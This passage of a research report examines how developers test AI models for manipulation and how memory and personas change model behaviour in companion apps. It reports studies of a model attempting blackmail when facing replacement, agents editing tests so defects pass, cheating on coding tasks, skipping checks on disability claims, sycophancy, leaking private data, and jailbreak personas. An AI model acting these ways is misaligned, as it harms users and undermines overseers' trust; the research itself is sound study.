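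This falls well short of the standard that Dassanayake and colleagues proposed, though they meant a more drastic kind of success than a changed opinion. Even if none of the 421 people had changed their opinion, the testers could have been 99% confident only that the success rate was below about 1.1%, eleven times the suggested limit. Some people did change their opinion. Google claims that the effect was too small to imply severe harm, not that the model fails to change opinions.

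Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, in Deep Think mode, in which the model spends more computation on reasoning. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. That ratio means the odds of a change of view were 3.6 times as high after talking to the model as after reading the cards. The model card reports only the ratio, not the share of people who changed their view. If 20% of the people who read the cards did, the figure for the chatbot would be 47%. If 5% did, it would be 16%.

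Neither document states what odds ratio would reach the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the AI blogger thezvi complained that Google ran its safety tests but published only a quick summary of them.

The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes more scaffolding for the cybersecurity tests than for the manipulation test. In the cybersecurity tests, the model could run commands and search the web, software prompted it to plan, and it had up to 200 attempts at a challenge. For the manipulation test, the report mentions a set of instructions but no persona, no memory of the participant and no way for the model to start a conversation. These tests predate version 3.1 of the framework, so they don't show how Google will interpret "appropriate scaffolding".

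### OpenAI dropped persuasion, and xAI uses its old test

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk until April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

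OpenAI said, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on standards and laws for tracing where online content comes from. Thezvi found the argument unconvincing. Tracing content may help against political propaganda, but it would do little for most users of a companion app, who already know that an AI wrote the messages.

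The last criterion may be the hardest for manipulation to meet. Dependence on a companion would probably build over months, and a person can often recover from it. Google also cites the slower pace of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as arguments against very costly security for models capable of it, though it kept manipulation as a category.

The same revision affected deployers more directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but called dropping this requirement a quiet reduction in its commitments.

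OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is organised around "systemic risk", a term from EU law. OpenAI therefore treats manipulation as a risk to manage under this framework but leaves it out of the Preparedness Framework. This may change, because the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

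xAI still uses MakeMeSay, one of OpenAI's old persuasion tests. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first, and loses if the other model guesses the word or 15 turns go by. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small model, Grok 3 Mini. xAI concluded that because Grok had done badly at "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark", the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

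That inference works only if winning the game and manipulating people dangerously require the same ability. A model that loses the game may still be able to manipulate people in other ways. Oddly, the older Grok 4 did better, winning 13% of its games. The newer model may have become worse at manipulation, but it may also not have used its full ability, or the score may depend mostly on chance and on the opponent. No humans took part, so the test can't show how Grok affects people. This claim has the weakest evidence of the inability claims discussed here.

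In the same document, xAI reports how often Grok cooperated with misuse when testers replaced its standing instructions. This result is more relevant to deployers, who might replace those instructions to add a persona. The rate was 16% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 4.20, a rise xAI attributes to the newer model being better at following instructions. The test covered misuse in general rather than manipulation specifically, but it shows that a model can become both more useful to deployers and easier to misdirect.

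### What Anthropic's results show

Anthropic's published experiments would not support a simple claim that its models cannot manipulate people dangerously. In 2024, its researchers found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments written by Claude 3 Opus and arguments written by people. In 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it was about to be replaced. Dassanayake and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the threat is growing.

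Each result provides only part of the evidence needed for a claim about dangerous manipulation. The 2024 experiment measured the effect of a written argument, which may have been rational. The blackmail scenarios tested what the model would attempt against a fictional engineer. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definitions, blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, though Dassanayake and colleagues count it as both. Since Claude could already match human writers in 2024, a claim that a later Claude model cannot manipulate people dangerously would have to rest on the difference between writing a persuasive argument and seriously harming someone.

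### Simulated users and a deployer's instructions

Outside researchers have tested something closer to what a deployer does. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 13 models through four-turn conversations in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping advice and life decisions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user and scored the transcripts from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

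Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini's score doesn't contradict Google's finding that the model was below the alert threshold, because CogManip scores mostly reflect what a model attempts, and Akbulut and colleagues found that attempts predict effects poorly. The total is also a rough measure, because one of the strategies it includes, in which the assistant holds back what it can do, was associated with slightly more resistance from the simulated users.

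Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. In one set, they told the assistant to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. A companion app's persona text could easily contain similar instructions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, scores rose by 0.70 points for encouraging dependence and 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and the simulated users became less able to hold their own position. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered the same scores by more, 1.41 and 1.03 points. The default behaviour must therefore have included a fair amount of both behaviours, though each scenario already gave the assistant an objective.

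With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions changed the users' resistance much, which Yue and colleagues attribute to stronger safety training. That is good news for people who use apps built on GPT-5.4, but the result concerns whether the model will manipulate people, so it isn't evidence that the model can't. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, so deployers can run it with whatever instructions they like.

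Encouragement of dependence and emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns, even in conversations of only four turns. If real conversations follow the same pattern, short tests will tend to miss the tactics that matter most for AI companions. But a language model played the lonely person, and another run of the same model scored its "resistance", so people who are actually lonely may respond differently.

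### The developers' tests compared

The table leaves out CogManip, which no developer has used to support the conclusions described here. The OpenAI entry describes the company's Preparedness Framework, and the Anthropic entry describes a research result that was not tied to a release decision.

| Developer and model | Test | Configuration tested | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 610 people in Britain, chatbot compared with flip cards | Text chat with instructions to persuade and optional manipulative techniques | Beat the cards on most measures, but did not reach the critical level |
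| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Changes of belief compared with a non-AI baseline | Deep Think mode | Largest odds ratio 3.6, below the alert threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Codeword game against Grok 3 Mini | A single agent without added safeguards, for up to 15 turns | Won 8% of games, so no significant risk from advanced persuasion |
| OpenAI, all models (since April 2025) | No persuasion test required by the Preparedness Framework | None specified | Persuasion falls outside the framework's criteria for severe harm |
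| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Written arguments compared with people's | Written arguments only | About as persuasive as human writers, with no claim of inability |

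## Does a model behave differently once it has memory and a persona?

Google's published description of its manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro mentions neither a persona nor a memory of the participant. Researchers can measure how much these additions matter by giving the same model the same task with and without them. Such experiments have found some very large changes in behaviour, but some models barely changed, and one changed a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

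### Notes from harmless sessions

Liang and colleagues found some of the largest changes in experiments where agents wrote overbroad notes after small coding chores. The researchers then opened a fresh session, put the note in front of an unrelated task and recorded what the agent did. They also ran the task with no memory, and with the raw transcript of the chore in place of the note.

A language model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the new tasks a median of 9. In one of the new tasks, the agent had to apply a batch of disability assessments marked as reviewed. One row listed a blind claimant's status as not confirmed, because the request for evidence had gone out in a format he couldn't read. An agent that read the details would have had good reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often five Claude models went ahead without asking, across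 100 everyday scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

When a user told Sonnet 4.6 not to bother asking about a stale to-do file, this in effect also removed the model's caution about disability benefits. Notes usually made the model less safe than transcripts did, perhaps because a transcript still shows what the user was talking about. The wording of the note explains only part of the effect, since notes that stated a fairly narrow permission led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones. A deployer therefore couldn't solve the problem just by screening notes for sweeping language.

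The notes from emotional conversations, in which users had asked for kindness, made the models judge the users' work more generously. Liang and colleagues showed each model two poems, told it that the user had written the weaker one, and asked which was better. Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem 21% of the time without memory and 55% with the note. All five Claude models chose it more often with the note, by 26 to 35 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so 93% of the time, up from 65%. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 also missed errors in 29% of the user's incorrect maths solutions, compared with 22% without them.

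Other users had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, and notes from those sessions made the models more critical instead. With these notes, Opus 4.7 wrongly found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The same model can therefore flatter one user and harshly criticize another, depending on a single earlier conversation with each.

In a third set of experiments, the agents first repaired software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. These tests were out of date, so updating them was the right repair. The agents then received correct tests that had caught real defects, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 3% of cases without memory, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect. With its own notes from ten earlier repairs, it did so in 82%. On another benchmark, which measures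 cheating on impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74% with memory, while Fable 5's stayed almost level at 18% and 19%.

Fable 5's results offer hope that better models will fix this, but they are uneven. Its preference for the user's weaker poem rose, as it did for the other models, and when given the notes about uncritical feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Its good score on the broken safeguards was also partly due to a safety filter that ended many sessions early, because the researchers counted those sessions as not hiding the defect.

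Liang and colleagues wrote the high-stakes scenarios to expose failures, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also loaded the note into every new session. In an app that retrieves only a few memories at a time, a note about a to-do file might never reach the model when it handles something important.

### What happens as the memory grows

A companion app accumulates memories for months, so its behaviour in the first week may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the twentieth. Measuring this change is harder than it looks because the conversations also change over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from the 20 months up to August 2001. An email assistant with memory committed more and more violations, such as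 leaking private information, as it worked through the emails. But so did an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

Their solution was to keep the test questions fixed and vary only the memory:

1. Feed the assistant the first 200 interactions and save a copy of its memory.
2. Ask a fixed set of 40 harmless questions, called probes, without letting the assistant store them.
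3. Ask the same model the same questions with no memory at all.
4. Repeat with the first 400 interactions, then 600, and so on.

The researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory store. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records.

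The researchers tried eight memory designs. Some, including the scoring system of Park and colleagues, searched the whole history for related material. With these, the rate of violations rose as the history grew, reaching roughly 30% to 50% in two simulated offices. With a design that kept only recent exchanges, the rate stayed flat, mostly between 10% and 20%. Retrieving summaries led to more violations, because summaries could merge facts from separate occasions into a claim that nobody had made. When the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, the upward trend mostly remained, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

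The absolute rates are inflated because the stress test used questions that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run. A random set of questions produced lower rates with the same upward trend. Mia's case also differs from that of a medical office, because a companion app would normally keep a separate store for each user. She would be more likely to refer to someone as the user's ex after the two have married, or to mistake two bad evenings for a pattern of despair, than to leak one user's secrets to another.

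Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in agents on OpenClaw and a comparable platform, SecLaw. Before each of 20 programming tasks, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work. They planted fake passwords in the files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's output or logs. Violations rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so even a test with memory may not predict how the same model behaves in another company's software.

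A partial remedy is a program that examines the question and the retrieved memories before the model replies. In the two simulated offices, it caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but its scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A deployer might accept that if a warning only made the model reply without memory, though this would be a bigger drawback for a product marketed on remembering people.

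### User profiles and flattery

Apart from the Enron emails, the experiments described so far used invented histories. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally send to an AI, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile based on it.

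Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user or flattery of them. To measure it, Jain and colleagues chose ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where the community had decided the person did. They rewrote each story so that a student could plausibly have sent it. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human readers about 82% of the time.

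| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

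In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the history did not. If so, part of the 45-point rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the instruction rather than the information about the student. The distinction hardly matters to someone using a companion app, because the app is likely to supply both the profile and the instruction.

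Some models became more sycophantic even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. Conversations about facts and writing tasks raised the rate of sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama result needs some caution because the researchers had to exclude the many long contexts in which that model produced gibberish.

Jain and colleagues also asked whether models tilt political explanations towards the user's own views. The students rated the answers on a four-point scale. Adding the history alone made no significant difference. But the more accurately a model inferred a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to that student's views, by about a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate. Unlike flattery, which seems to need little or no knowledge of the user, this subtler mirroring depends on it. From two weeks of mostly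 practical questions, GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and a companion app would probably learn more.

GPT 5.1 remained stable, so a rise in flattery isn't inevitable. That result may not hold for its successors, since GPT-5.6 became considerably kinder about bad poems in Liang and colleagues' experiments. But the two tests used different tasks and kinds of memory, so they don't show that the newer model is worse.

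### Positions that change during a conversation

Accumulated text can also change the positions a model takes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked again. They use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives, and make no claim about what happens inside it.

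After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. The safety questions were ones that one model had agreed to answer and the other had refused, which probably made changed answers more likely than on a random set of questions.

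Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on matters such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own web research on political figures, Grok 4 changed about 11% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. Some of these answers might have changed anyway if the models had simply been asked twice, which makes the smallest figures hard to interpret.

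Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which each available tool implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's tool choices changed in 40.6% of cases. In the persuasion experiments, stated answers moved early and then levelled off, but actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. A test that ends after a few turns could therefore miss much of the change in an agent's actions.

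In these experiments, other people's words influenced the model, which is the reverse of manipulation by the model. This still matters for a character like Mia. If a user argues every evening that friends can't be trusted, Mia might gradually start to express the same view, and it would then seem to the user that she had reached it independently.

### How far a persona moves a model from its trained character

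Developers train their models to play a particular character, the helpful assistant, and a persona instruction asks the model to play someone else. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far the model moves. While a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read if they have the weights. Lu and colleagues instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies:

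axis = average for the assistant − average for the roles

The result is a direction in activation space. The researchers place any new reply by measuring how far its activations point along that direction. Consultant and reviewer personas are near the assistant's end, and ghost and bard personas are near the other.

To test whether this distance is related to safety, they had each model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also matters, because models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

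Role instructions written to defeat a model's safeguards worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same harmful requests without a role succeeded in less than 5% of cases. Most companion personas are not written for that purpose, so these results are evidence of what a persona can do when someone deliberately misuses it, but little evidence of how an ordinary friendly character affects a model.

The subject of a conversation can move a model away from its usual assistant character even when no persona has been added. Lu and colleagues used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models they tested stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. Emotional disclosures, which a companion app invites, were among the messages that moved them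 furthest. How close a reply was to the assistant character depended much more on the user's latest message than on how close the model had been before, and practical questions could bring the model back.

In one of these conversations, a simulated user told the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to "be with you forever" and didn't suggest talking to anyone else. It also missed a possible reference to suicide. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the activations held within the assistant's normal range, Qwen remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

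The replay is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the activations directly and the behaviour changed as a result. The same technique cut harmful answers to the hostile role instructions by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an API customer doesn't normally have. None of the three was a frontier model even when the work appeared, and newer models may keep their character more consistently.

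### Evidence that the surrounding software matters little

The best evidence against a general effect comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of agent software. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses and excluded the rest, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini.

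In the simplest design, ReAct, the model reasoned in steps and could use tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent design, a second copy of the model criticised the draft, and the first could revise it once. Each design lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, from 75.9%. Gringras had committed in advance to treating results within 2 points of each other as equivalent, and both designs passed that test. Passing it is stronger evidence of equivalence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

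The third design, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. But much of this apparent decline in safety occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice and the software usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none.

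A question's format can affect scores even without any agent software. On the same sycophancy questions, models scored 19.6 points better when they wrote their own answers than when they picked from a list. The sizes of these gaps aren't settled. Gringras's blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, about the first version of the study, gave a gap of 16.2 points for the bias questions, but the revised paper gives 4.8. Gringras also built the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the drop under map-reduce remained in an analysis without that model.

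The effects differed widely between models, most of all for sycophancy. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The average change across the models was only 0.4 points. A developer who relied on that average would wrongly conclude that the software had no effect on sycophancy in these two models.

These results are compatible with the large effects of memory, because Gringras tested ways of organising a model's work and none of them added a personal history or a character. The wording that the software added affected accuracy. In a follow-up with 300 bias questions, a neutral chain of calls changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The same chain with forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points in Mistral Large 2. A persona and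 a set of memories are also wording that the software adds, so a developer has more reason to worry about the text a deployer puts into its calls than about the number of calls.

The studies of memory are also less affected by the problem with question formats. Liang, Al-Tawaha, Jain and their colleagues asked the same questions in the same format with and without memory, so a missing list of options can't explain their results.

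### What the experiments leave out

These experiments measured whether a model skipped a check, leaked a password, cheated on a test, praised a bad poem, changed its answer or complied with a harmful request. None measured whether the model's output changed what a person believed or did. Jain and colleagues used real people's histories, but those people only rated political explanations. Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulative language often did not measurably increase persuasion, so worse output does not necessarily mean more influence.

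Flattery is an especially awkward measure of manipulation, because a sycophantic model gives way to the user rather than getting the user to give way. More flattery could make a model worse at talking someone out of an opinion, but better at hardening an opinion they already hold or at keeping them in the conversation. A companion app that sells subscriptions may only need to keep people talking.

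The experiments also cover only part of what a deployer can add. In all of them, the model responded to a task or message that someone gave it. None tested how a model's behaviour changes when its character can choose when to write to a user, or when software selects its replies for engagement.

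## Do weeks of contact influence people more than a single conversation?

Weeks of contact can make people more attached to a chatbot, but researchers have not yet shown that it makes the chatbot more persuasive. It might, because after a few months a character like Mia has a lot of information about the user, and the user has had time to grow fond of Mia. Researchers have studied the effect of that information mostly within single conversations. They have studied fondness in trials lasting from five days to a month, but those trials rarely report whether anyone's beliefs changed.

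### What a model gains from knowing the user

In three experiments, giving AI models information about the user barely increased their persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and most then talked to a model for about nine minutes before rating it again. Models given a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Information about the user added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three ways of supplying it added more than one point.

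Two other teams reported larger benefits from personalisation. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to suit a reader's personality or political views. People found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones, and the tailoring also affected how much they would pay or donate, according to a summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, criticise that kind of debate because researchers assign the claims, which may not match what participants believe. People may give up an assigned position more easily than one they actually hold.

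These results conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues tailored one-way messages, whereas the models in Hackenburg's experiments held conversations. People explain their views in conversation, so a model can adapt to them without a profile, and having one adds less. The studies also measured different outcomes. A reader can find a message persuasive because it suits their personality and still not change their mind.

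A short profile is also a poor substitute for months of memory. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the user's starting opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. Mia's notes could include which arguments the user rejected last month and what they regret about the breakup. The notes could also help the software choose an evening when the user feels low. The small gain from a profile doesn't show that such notes would be useless, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

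Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scorer on changes of opinion instead of engagement and had it choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for two open-weight Llama models, about five times the gain from supplying personal information, but only about 0.6 points for closed models from large developers. The smaller Llama, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A deployer who did the same could make a weak model considerably more persuasive.

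### How long one conversation's effect lasts

One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on opinions remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer and found that most of the effect had disappeared after five to ten months. In the same paper, the share of people who donated money was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking to a human canvasser. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

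*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements still differed two weeks after a short chat. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the chatbot was told to push low ratings up and high ratings down. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time, so this is fairly weak evidence.

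An effect that lasts is not the same as one that accumulates. Suppose that a character raises the same subject every week, that each conversation shifts the user's opinion by the same amount, and that 40% of each shift remains after four weeks. The fraction that survives one week is then 0.4 to the power of ¼, or about 0.80, and the total levels off at

1 ÷ (1 − 0.80) ≈ 5

times the effect of one conversation. But if the first conversation has already persuaded everyone who was open to the argument, the later ones might add nothing. They could even backfire if the user gets tired of the subject.

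Carrillo and colleagues have published data that could help answer this question. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion. The paper does not report whether opinion change grew from week to week. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because no group had only one conversation. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, not to argue for a fixed position.

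Weeks of contact could also help a persuader by building trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this over a shorter period. Participants answered questions, with about 90% confidence on average, and then discussed them with a persuader, either a person or a language model, who sometimes disagreed. Persuaders won 69% of the first disagreements, before participants knew anything about their record, and 70% after a run of helpful answers, not a significant change. Language models with a mixed record did worse than those with a helpful one. People seem to have trusted the persuader from the start, so helpful answers preserved that trust without adding to it. Trust in a companion may develop differently, because it probably depends on affection as well as accuracy.

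### Trials that lasted for weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

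The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. On a four-point loneliness scale, people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics, but they were slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

The study's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have led them to talk more.

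*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's manner. The researchers altered the activations of an open-weight Llama model to make it friendlier and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, at five levels. The 1,996 British adults in the trial each talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the model had summaries of their earlier conversations.

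People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but as the novelty wore off, this advantage fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end rather than a steadily growing bond.

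About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder at parting from it, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. Out of every 11 people, this pattern affected one more among those who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The study classified people by whether their ratings rose or fell, so the pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis. A month of contact with the relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on mental health or social life.

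Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to the chatbot only once, which allows a rough comparison between a month of daily use and a single session. At the end of the month, 44% of the daily users chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of the single-session group. A month with a relationship-seeking version raised interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with a cold version, while a single session had no detectable effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and the single-session group answered the companionship question a month after their only chat, while the daily users answered it just after a chat.

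Memory had surprisingly little effect, and for attachment, at least, it seems to matter less than persona. People noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's recall at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. But it made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, or to their wellbeing. Memory moved their view of the chatbot 3 points along a scale from tool to friend, while the relationship-seeking persona moved it more than 14 points.

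The trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind supports this, although it lasted only five days. Each day, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had either summaries of earlier sessions, a profile from a long intake survey, or no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points on a scale where the average was 4.2. Neither the summaries nor the profile changed how close they felt or how quickly that closeness grew.

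Memory may have had subtler effects. The number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group, even though those participants did not report more intimate conversations. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a puzzle task, though not more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they need to be replicated. If the disclosure finding holds up, a companion with memory could collect more material for persuasion without the user noticing the increase.

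On the first day, people in both personalised groups said they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so the cause may have been its instruction to personalise its replies. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. A one-day test of a personalised system could therefore underestimate how likely people are to take its advice later.

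*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery over three weeks. The study assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. None of the chatbots kept memories between sessions. People with the flattering chatbot were more inclined than the neutral group to ask their chatbot for advice, and almost as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. The difference in willingness to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, so the extra weeks don't seem to have increased it much.

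The trials had conflicting results on whether people feel better understood over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, this feeling grew with both the flattering and the neutral chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week, and fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. The trials used different models, topics and frequencies of contact, any of which could explain the conflict.

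*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and more sociable than those who stopped for one day. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of heavy and light users, because the researchers decided who stopped for longer. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when its users do not think of it as a friend. The experiment excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most attached to it.

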